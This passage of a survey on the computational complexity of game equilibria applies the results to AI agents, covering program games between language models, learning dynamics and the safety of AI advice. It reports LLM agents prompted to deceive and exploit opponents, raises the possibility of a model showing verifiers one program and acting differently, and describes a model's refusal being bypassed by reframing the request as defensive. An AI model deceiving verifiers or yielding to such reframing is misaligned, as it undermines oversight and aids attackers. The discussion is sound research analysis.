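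In games where each player has two moves and interacts with only a few others, an approximate equilibrium with error 1/2 is easy to find, because a player that flips a coin is at most 1/2 short of its best reply. Deligkas and three colleagues proved that finding an equilibrium with any smaller constant error is PPAD-hard.

### Random and perturbed games

Hard games may also be rare. Imre Bárány, Santosh Vempala and Adrian Vetta studied two-player games whose payoffs are independent random numbers from a uniform or normal distribution. As Collevecchio and colleagues report, such a game usually has an equilibrium in which each player uses only two moves, and a simple search finds it in about n³ steps. The probability that no such equilibrium exists shrinks at least as fast as 1/log n.

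This does not make the average running time polynomial. If the search fails, the best-known fallback is the Lemke–Howson algorithm, whose proven bound is about $2.6^n$ steps for a game with $n$ moves per player. With 100 moves per player, that is about $10^{41}$ steps, so even one failure in a million games could raise the average to $10^{35}$. Whether random games of this kind can be solved in polynomial time on average has been open for 20 years.

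Collevecchio and colleagues answered it for most values of p in games where each payoff is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If p is large, some cell almost certainly gives both players 1, and that cell is an equilibrium. With twenty moves per player and p = 1/2, the chance that no such cell exists is about $10^{-50}$, so the fallback hardly affects the average. If p is very small, some pair of moves probably leaves neither player with a winning alternative. For values in between, the algorithm looks for moves that beat one another in a circle, as in matching pennies, and checks that no outside move beats more than one of them. The question remains open for narrow ranges of p near 1/n and 1/√n.

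A more realistic model than a table of random payoffs starts from any game and adds a little random noise to each payoff. If the noise never exceeds 0.001, each strategy's expected payoff changes by at most 0.001, so an exact equilibrium of the noisy game is a 0.002-equilibrium of the original. A fast algorithm for noisy games would therefore find approximate equilibria of all games. Finding approximate equilibria is PPAD-complete for the polynomially small errors that Chen and colleagues considered, so noise of that size makes the problem easy only if randomised algorithms can solve every PPAD problem in polynomial time.

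### Learning without a model of the opponent

Players who meet repeatedly can also adjust their strategies without computing an equilibrium. In fictitious play, which G. W. Brown proposed in 1949, each player treats the frequencies of the other's past moves as a fixed mixed strategy and plays a best reply to it. In zero-sum games, the players' average payoffs approach the equilibrium payoffs. But in 1964, Lloyd Shapley found a non-zero-sum variant of rock-paper-scissors in which fictitious play does not converge to a Nash equilibrium.

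No-regret learning needs even less of a model. A player's regret is the average payoff of the best single move in hindsight minus the player's own average payoff. One method, exponential weights, starts every move with a weight of 1. After each round, the player multiplies each weight by $e^{ηr}$, where r is what that move would have earned and η controls the speed of learning, and then chooses moves with probabilities proportional to their weights. Unlike a Bayesian learner, the player does not need beliefs that include the opponent's true strategy.

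With payoffs between 0 and 1 and a suitable η, the average regret over T rounds is at most $\sqrt{\ln n/(2T)}$, whatever the opponent does. In a zero-sum game with a million moves per player, 443 rounds are enough to bring both players' regret below 1/8. The players' average strategies over those rounds then form an equilibrium with an error of at most 1/4, because no fixed row would have earned the row player over 1/8 more than their average payoff, and no fixed column would have held them to over 1/8 less. Each round still requires computing the payoffs of a million moves, but there are far fewer rounds than the $10^{5844}$ pairs of lists for general games.

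In games that are not zero-sum, no-regret play leads to a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over combinations of moves in which no player would gain, on average, by committing to a fixed move before learning anything about the draw. This follows because, when the moves come from one of the T rounds picked at random, a player's average gain from committing to a fixed move is exactly its regret.

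In a correlated equilibrium, each player must also be willing to follow its recommendation after hearing it. Suppose a mediator in rock-paper-scissors tells both players to make the same randomly chosen move. Each player earns 0 on average and would do no better by committing to a fixed move, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a player told to play rock knows the other will play rock too, and would switch to paper.

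A coarse correlated equilibrium is often not a Nash equilibrium because it can let players coordinate in ways that independent strategies can't reproduce. Suppose two players in the game of chicken take turns daring while the other swerves. Each earns −2 on average. Always swerving would have earned −2.5 and always daring −4.5, so neither has any regret. If each instead chose its move by flipping its own coin, both would sometimes dare together. Each would earn −3.5 on average and could gain 1 by always swerving.

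No other learning rule can fix this quickly in all games if each player initially knows only its own payoffs. In a zero-sum game, such players can find an approximate equilibrium by exchanging on the order of log² n/ε² bits. Roughgarden presents a theorem of Yakov Babichenko and Aviad Rubinstein showing that in general two-player games the number of bits needed grows as a power of n, even if a small constant error is allowed. Because the theorem concerns communication rather than computing time, it would hold even if P equalled NP.

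### Which hardness results survive approximation

The sampling argument also shows that a good equilibrium is easier to find if it only has to be approximate. The lists preserve each player's payoff to within ε/2, so if some exact equilibrium gives each player a payoff of at least r, the search finds an ε-equilibrium that gives each player at least r − ε/2. For constant ε, the search takes quasi-polynomial time.

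The exact question seems much harder. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, recommend replacing the refuted hypothesis with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which dates from 1990. It states that for every constant δ above zero, no algorithm solves SAT in $2^{L^{1-δ}}$ steps on formulas of length L. They show that lower bounds of this form carry over through reductions. Conitzer and Sandholm's game has 3n + m + 1 moves per player for a formula with n variables and m clauses. Under the hypothesis, therefore, no algorithm can decide in $2^{N^{1-δ}}$ steps whether a game with N moves per player has a good exact equilibrium. Accepting a lower payoff does not help if the equilibrium must still be exact.

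Whether approximation makes a succinct game easier depends on why the game is hard. If the game has many players with two moves each, checking an approximate equilibrium is easy, because one can estimate each move's payoff by sampling the other players' moves from their strategies. If one player has exponentially many moves, one move may give a payoff of 1 while all the others give 0, and finding that move is as hard as in the exact problem.

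| Hard problem | If errors are allowed |
|---|---|
| Finding an equilibrium of a two-player game | PPAD-complete for errors that shrink polynomially, quasi-polynomial for small constants, polynomial above 0.3095 |
| Finding an equilibrium with high payoffs | Quasi-polynomial for a constant error in both the strategies and the payoffs |
| Choosing pure moves so that a fraction α of many players use one of their best options, in the top fraction β | Still NP-hard whenever α is above β |
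| Best reply to a polynomial-time program | Still NP-hard to guarantee any fixed share above 20% of the best total |
| Best reply to an automaton picked at random | Still NP-hard within some constant factor |
| Best reply that no program can compute | Computable replies may be limited to 2.5 when 4 is possible |
| Threat point in a three-player game | The proof covers only errors below about 1/(3n²) |

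The result in the row on random automata follows from the PCP theorem, which shows that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction of the clauses. In the game built from such a formula, the replier's average payoff is 5 if the formula is satisfiable and lower by a fixed amount if every assignment violates at least that fraction.

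Other results apply only to exact questions. Whether an equilibrium is unique has no useful approximate version, since a tiny change to an ε-equilibrium usually gives another one. In the encounters built from formulas, every outcome satisfies all the players except possibly the checker, so ignoring one violated strategy makes the problem trivial. The proof about teams with separate observations guarantees only a tiny loss when no correct tiling exists. On a grid of a trillion cells, a single pair of badly matched neighbours lowers the team's expected payoff by about $10^{-24}$. Whether a proof fits within k symbols and whether a statement about beliefs is true are yes-or-no questions, and an approximate answer to either has no obvious meaning.

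## What the results imply for advanced AI systems

The theorems describe idealised players, so applying them to AI systems requires evidence about how those systems play. Large language models can read and write programs, which lets researchers run program games that they could previously study only in theory.

### Language models that read each other's programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models can predict a program's behaviour from its code. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked twelve models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. The most accurate model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. Replacing all the names in the code with meaningless strings lowered its accuracy only to 84%, so it was not just recognising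 names such as "tit for tat". The models did worse on strategies that randomise.

This task is computationally easy because running the program for ten rounds gives the answer. The opponent also always cooperates, so no prediction depends on another prediction.

In the second experiment, two copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. In each stage, each copy wrote a Python program that received the other program's code as input, and the two programs played ten rounds. Before writing, each copy could read the other's program from the previous stage. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the usual payoffs, and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player earns 1 for picking up a coin of its own colour and loses 2 whenever the other player takes one.

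The prompts gave each agent one of three goals: to maximise its payoff, to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone (cooperative agents), or to do so using deception where that helps (deceptive agents). All three kinds generally earned the most against cooperative agents. The other two kinds exploited cooperative agents only moderately, and deceptive agents did not earn much more than their opponents. In GPT-4o's classification of the tactics, deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often and were the only kind to use feints more than rarely. One deceptive agent wrote a Coin Game program that simulated a greedy opponent's reply to each of its own possible moves and picked the move with the best result.

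The programs used each other's code most in the first stage and far less afterwards, when the agents instead adapted each new program to what they had seen in earlier stages. Only 9.9% of the later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on short variants of tit for tat. These react only to past moves, which avoids the problem of two programs that each need to predict the other.

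Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated how a population of agents would change if goals that earn more than average became more common. Purely selfish agents would take over in the Coin Game, while in the Prisoner's Dilemma a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive ones would both be stable. The calculation compares only three prompts, so it does not show that the agents reached a program equilibrium.

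### Agents defined by numbers

A neural network's behaviour depends on numerical parameters, not on rules that another program can easily read. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) studies players of this kind. Each player chooses a number as its parameter, and its probability of cooperating rises with that number plus γ times the other player's number, so the coupling γ measures how strongly each player responds to the other. Each player repeatedly adjusts its number in the direction that raises its own payoff.

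Suppose both players start by cooperating half the time in the usual Prisoner's Dilemma. If one player raises its probability of cooperating by a small amount, it loses 1.5 times that amount. The other player's probability rises by γ times that amount, which gains the first player 3.5γ times the amount. Selfish learning therefore moves towards cooperation if 3.5γ is more than 1.5, or γ is above 3/7.

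These players don't need to simulate each other or search for proofs, because one formula gives both probabilities. In the basic model, however, the coupling is a fixed part of the game. When Todorov and colleagues let neural networks learn the coupling, networks that started well above the threshold reached high payoffs, but networks that started with no coupling did not reliably find it. Agents that can represent a cooperative arrangement may therefore still never learn it.

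### Whether language models approach equilibrium

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, asks whether language models reach a Nash equilibrium in repeated games without special training. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem assumes that players always play a best reply to their full beliefs, but language models choose their outputs partly at random. Kang's agent instead draws one hypothesis about the opponent's strategy from its beliefs and plays a best reply to it.

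With payoffs between 0 and 1, this lowers the agent's payoff by at most the probability that two hypotheses drawn independently from its beliefs would differ. If the agent gives 90% to one hypothesis and 10% to another, the loss is at most 0.18. At 99% and 1%, it is at most about 0.02. The loss shrinks towards zero as evidence accumulates, and Kang proves that play eventually comes close to an ε-Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game.

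The proof relies on the strong assumptions that the agent has a finite list of hypotheses and that the opponent's true strategy is on it, so the grain of truth problem does not arise. The theorem also excludes games such as rock-paper-scissors, in which any player that settled on one move would fall below its threat point once the opponent responded to it.

Kang tested the theory by having Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, play five games against a copy of itself: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a coordination game, and three simple games that model price promotions, a seller choosing the quality of its goods, and a helper whose support may encourage the recipient to shirk. Each game lasted at least 200 rounds, and Kang scored rounds 190 to 200 over 20 matches. The table shows the share of those rounds that matched each target, as a range across the five games.

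| Method | Any equilibrium | Cooperative plan from the prompt | Same plan, payoffs unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a move directly | 100% in four games, 0% in the seller game | 0% | 0–10% |
| Predict the next move, then choose | 100% | 0% | 0–15% |
| Guess the opponent's strategy, then plan ahead | 100% | 99.5–100% | 73–79% |

Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma counts as a success in the first column of results. For the second column, the prompt described a cooperative plan and instructed the model to expect the opponent to follow it. In the planning method, the model also picked the opponent's strategy from a short list, and the surrounding procedure then tried out candidate replies to it. The experiment therefore shows that such an agent can keep to a suggested plan, but it does not show that the agent would find one. The games were also not computationally hard, because their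 payoff tables have at most nine cells and finding a best reply is easy when there are only a few candidate strategies.

Measurements of strategic behaviour can also be wrong. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) re-examined their own earlier results from 1,855 games among seven models. They had limited each answer to 1,024 tokens (word fragments), which caused some models to return empty answers. The software replaced each empty answer with a fixed move and scored it as the model's choice. This error produced 35.7% of the recorded moves in a game where two players try to arrive at the same word, and the published profile of Kimi K2 was invalid.

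The first version of Pechon-Elkins and Chun's paper also compared the models with the wrong equilibrium. In their bluffing game, each player receives a secret number from 1 to 6, claims a number at least that high, and can challenge the other's claim. A challenger gains 4 for catching a bluff and loses 2 for a false accusation, so challenging is worthwhile only if the chance of a bluff is more than a third. In the equilibrium computed for the corrected version, a player with a 1 claims 5 or 6, a player with a 2 claims 3 or 4, and all others are honest. Every claim of 3 or more is then a bluff exactly a third of the time. Averaged over players with a 1, 2 or 3, the bluffing rate is two thirds, but the first version had set the target at 34%.

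In the valid answers, the models' bluff rates ranged from 11% to 73%. A fixed bluff rate for each model predicted its choices at least as well as any of the equilibrium theories. Rewording the prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's rate from 8% to at least 65% but left Claude Haiku's near 59%. The models also cooperated about 90% of the time in a 15-round Prisoner's Dilemma. This is consistent with the unravelling argument, because nobody had told them how many rounds there would be.

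Most of these models are much weaker than the best systems of December 2026, so their mistakes are weak evidence about what current systems would do. But the mistakes show that agents can fail to reach an equilibrium for reasons unrelated to computational complexity, since a computer can solve the bluffing game exactly.

### Whether intractability undermines equilibrium as a prediction

If finding an equilibrium takes more time than the players have, they seem unlikely to play one. Ahunbay and colleagues describe tractability as a minimum requirement for a plausible solution concept, an idea they trace to Gilboa and Zemel. They use this standard to reject every concept that requires all players to avoid their worst response. They also note that in potential games, where an equilibrium always exists, players who keep switching to their best response may need exponentially many steps to reach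 one.

In *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), Roughgarden is more cautious about treating a fast algorithm as evidence that players will find an equilibrium, or a hardness result as evidence that they generally won't, though he calls both inferences "tempting". A Nash equilibrium can be a poor prediction even when it is easy to find. If two people want to meet somewhere in Manhattan, every intersection is an equilibrium, so the concept doesn't predict where they will meet. Roughgarden also thinks that critics of an equilibrium concept should offer an alternative, and he discusses two tractable ones, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria.

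He also doubts that a fast algorithm shows much about behaviour, since people don't choose their moves by solving linear programs. Fictitious play is a more natural process, but Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan proved in 2014 that it can take exponentially many rounds even in zero-sum games, if ties between moves are always broken in the least helpful way. His doubt applies less to AI systems, because they can run a linear-programming solver before they move.

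*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) defends the argument from complexity. It discusses an earlier theorem that no learning process of a certain kind leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game. That theorem relies on a highly degenerate game and some technical assumptions. Without them it fails, because players could follow the rule "go directly to a fixed Nash equilibrium". But players cannot follow that rule unless they can find an equilibrium, and the paper concludes that complexity is the real obstacle to natural learning processes.

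The main weakness of this argument is that the hardness results concern the worst case. Two particular AI systems may face a small or zero-sum game, or settle for an approximate equilibrium. For large games without special structure, a coarse correlated equilibrium is a better prediction than a Nash equilibrium, since no-regret learners approach one. The hardness results most weaken the hope that AI systems will reliably find a good equilibrium when bad ones also exist.

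Critch and colleagues object to equilibrium as a prediction for a different reason. Most computer scientists could not predict what two copies of DupocBot would do against each other. If designers cannot predict what their programs will do, it makes little sense to assume that they have chosen best replies to each other's programs.

### Predicting an equally capable system

One system cannot always predict what another will do. Suppose system A has a method for predicting whether any given program will cooperate. System B can run A's method on B's own code and then do the opposite of what it predicts. This takes only slightly longer than making the prediction. A's method is therefore wrong about B or fails to reach an answer. If A's method uses less than all the time A has, B needs no more computing power than A. Finding a best reply can be even harder, because A must also work out how B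 would react to moves that A has not made.

Few designers would have reason to build a system like B. Unpredictability helps in games such as matching pennies, but a player can protect itself there by randomising, without predicting anyone. In games where both sides can gain from cooperating, a system usually benefits from being easy to predict, and its designers can build it that way.

Critch and colleagues show how other agents can reward code that is easy to verify. DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, so an opponent whose code is too tangled for that search gains nothing from being cooperative. They pose as an open problem the conditions under which a population containing such agents would evolve until every agent rewards verifiable cooperation. They also note that verification takes longer the more freely designers can vary their programs.

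Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also consider program games a promising way to design safe multi-agent systems, and cite *Foundations of Cooperative AI* by Vincent Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld in support. In their experiments, the programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma became simpler over time, although nobody asked the agents to write simple code.

Critch and colleagues argue that players in a one-off encounter often have a better option than a Nash equilibrium. To play a Nash equilibrium, each player must know what the other will do, so they must already understand each other to some extent. They could use that understanding to show each other binding commitments, and so cooperate in games where the Nash equilibrium is mutual defection.

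These results depend on the readable program being the one that acts. The rules of the game ensured this in the experiments, but elsewhere a language model could publish a short program and later act differently. Verifying the model itself would be much harder, because its behaviour depends on billions of parameters. The theorems about proofs could in principle apply to systems that don't reason in formal logic. According to Critch and colleagues, such a system must represent numbers and programs, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and reason about how much effort a derivation takes. They expect highly general reasoners to have these abilities, but nobody has shown that a trained neural network uses them reliably enough for the theorems to hold.

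### Whether more capability removes the obstacle

A more capable system can solve larger problems, but the gain may be small. If a method takes $2^n$ steps for a problem with $n$ variables, a computer a million times faster can handle only about twenty more variables in the same time.

Better algorithms could help more than faster hardware, and AI systems are already finding some. AI has helped to find better approximate equilibria of two-player games, but it has also helped to prove that approximate equilibria are hard to find in games with many players. The 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 have no practical use. Even with a practical algorithm for SAT, some questions about succinct games would provably still take exponential time, and some best replies would still not be computable.

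Opponents can become more capable too. The earlier program that cooperates only if its opponent's first moves satisfy a formula can check an assignment in time roughly proportional to the formula's length. With twice the computing power, it can therefore use 200 variables instead of 100. An opponent that relies on exhaustive search must then consider $2^{200}$ assignments instead of $2^{100}$, so it falls further behind even if its own computing power also doubles.

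This matters only if a player wants to be hard to respond to, and the program with the formula gets a low payoff. Many strategic problems also don't get larger as the players become more capable. Two systems that negotiate over twenty possible contracts face the same small game however capable they are. For such problems, more capability does remove the computational obstacle, but the players must still choose between several equilibria.

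### Guaranteeing that every equilibrium is acceptable

The designer of a market or protocol for AI agents may want a guarantee that a harmful move never occurs in equilibrium. One equilibrium in which the move occurs disproves the guarantee, and in a two-player game with a payoff table, anyone given that equilibrium can verify it quickly. Conitzer and Sandholm's construction implies that deciding whether the guarantee holds is co-NP-complete, so no known method gives a short proof of the guarantee in every game where it holds.

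The asymmetry is in how hard each answer is to prove, not in how hard it is to find. An algorithm that always decides whether a bad equilibrium exists also decides whether all equilibria are acceptable. But a failed search for a bad equilibrium is weak evidence that none exists. Counterexamples also lose some of their advantage in succinct games, where checking a single proposed equilibrium can be co-NP-complete.

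Designers can often limit the risk of a harmful outcome without checking each Nash equilibrium, by proving a bound that holds for all correlated equilibria. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, and linear programming can find the highest probability that any correlated equilibrium gives to the harmful outcome. If that probability is acceptably low, the probability under every Nash equilibrium is too.

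In the game of chicken, the harmful outcome is a crash, which happens when both players dare. A player told to dare gains 1 by obeying if the other swerves and loses 5 if the other dares, so it obeys only if the other is at least five times as likely to swerve as to dare. Each of the two outcomes in which only one player dares must therefore be at least five times as likely as a crash. This limits the probability of a crash to at most 1/11, or about 9%. The Nash equilibrium with the highest crash probability is the mixed one, where that probability is 1/36, or about 3%.

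The bound is valid but too pessimistic, so a designer who could tolerate a 5% risk would reject a game that is safe in every Nash equilibrium. However, the bound also covers no-regret learners in the long run, because correlated and coarse correlated equilibria coincide when each player has only two moves. A designer could instead choose rules that allow only one outcome, such as conditional strategies whose dependencies contain no cycles. These guarantees don't cover agents that play far from any equilibrium, as the models in the bluffing game did.

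### Unequal computing power

A player with more computing power may be able to exploit a weaker one, but the advantage it needs can be enormous, as it is for automata that play matching pennies. Being able to solve a single hard problem, such as factoring, can matter more than having more computing power overall.

An AI system that gives advice can change the balance between a stronger and a weaker player by doing the hard computation for the weaker one. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Opus 5.5 refused to suggest ways to make a coworker unhappy, but listed the tactics for someone who expected such treatment and wanted to prepare for it. An attacker can get the same list by sending the second request. Mattsson and colleagues ask whether a sufficiently capable AI could find advice that helps the defender but not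 the attacker.

In the model, the conflict is a zero-sum game in which both players know the payoff table. The players can quickly solve problems in a class called DET, which includes solving systems of linear equations with a single solution. Many processors working in parallel can solve these problems very quickly. Finding an optimal strategy for a zero-sum game from scratch takes polynomial time, but it is probably not in DET. The AI does not have the players' computational limits, but both players see its advice.

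The penalty kick shows why such advice helps both sides. Suppose the AI tells the kicker to kick left a third of the time. The goalkeeper can work out that diving left and diving right are then equally good, so the goalkeeper's optimal strategy must use both. It must also make the kicker indifferent between left and right, so the probability y of diving left satisfies 0.9 − 0.4y = 0.6 + 0.2y, which gives y = 1/2. In a larger game, the advice similarly shows which moves matter, leaving only a system of linear equations to solve.

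Mattsson and colleagues conclude that an AI cannot meet all of these conditions, provided that the attacker can solve every problem the defender can, as well as every problem in DET:

- The advice always lets the defender find an optimal strategy.
- In at least one game, the advice is not enough for the attacker to find one.
- Both players receive the same advice and everything they need to interpret it.

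The gap between DET and polynomial time has little practical importance, because an ordinary computer can solve most zero-sum games of moderate size. A second example involves an NP-complete problem. A defender divides resources of different strengths between two targets, left and right. An attacker with half the defender's total strength attacks one target. The stronger side there wins 1 and the other loses 1. A tie on the left averages 0, and a tie on the right counts as a win for the defender.

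If the strengths are 3, 5, 6 and 8, the defender can split them evenly by putting 3 and 8 on one side. The attacker's optimal strategy is then to attack the left target two thirds of the time. If the strengths are 3, 5, 6 and 10, no even split exists, and the attacker should choose each target half the time. Deciding whether an even split exists is NP-complete in general. But any optimal strategy for the defender uses an even split if there is one, so an attacker who sees the advice immediately knows which case applies.

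However, the harm in this model is limited. A defender who follows optimal advice in a zero-sum game keeps her guaranteed average even if the attacker reads the advice. In the first case above, she puts more than half her strength on the left a third of the time and splits it evenly otherwise, and she averages 1/3 whichever target the attacker chooses. The attacker gains protection against his own mistakes, since no defender can now average more than 1/3 against him. But real conflicts are rarely zero-sum, and information about a weapon or a software flaw can do far more damage than advice does in this model.

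Developers can avoid this result by removing one of its conditions. Some already restrict their newest models to approved users, so that attackers never see the advice. An AI could also ask questions that a real defender could answer more easily than an attacker, although an attacker may be able to imitate a defender. Developers could make the advice less precise, but this would weaken both sides, and Mattsson and colleagues expect commercial pressure to discourage it.

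Even private help from a well-informed AI can leave a defender worse off. In another of their games, a defender can guess which of two states is true or decline to guess, and an attacker chooses between two moves. The table gives the defender's payoff first.

| | Attacker plays left | Attacker plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Defender guesses correctly | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Defender declines to guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
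| Defender guesses wrongly | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without help, the defender declines to guess, the attacker plays right, and the defender earns 3. If an AI privately tells the defender the true state, guessing is always better for her than declining. The attacker expects her to guess and plays left, so she earns only 2. Like players who gain by feigning weakness, the defender would do better if she could credibly give up the AI's help.

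The main theorem assumes that the attacker has at least as much computing power as the defender. If the defender had more, the AI could in principle give advice that only the defender has the computing power to use. Mattsson and colleagues leave this case to future work, including whether limiting attackers' access to computing power would help.
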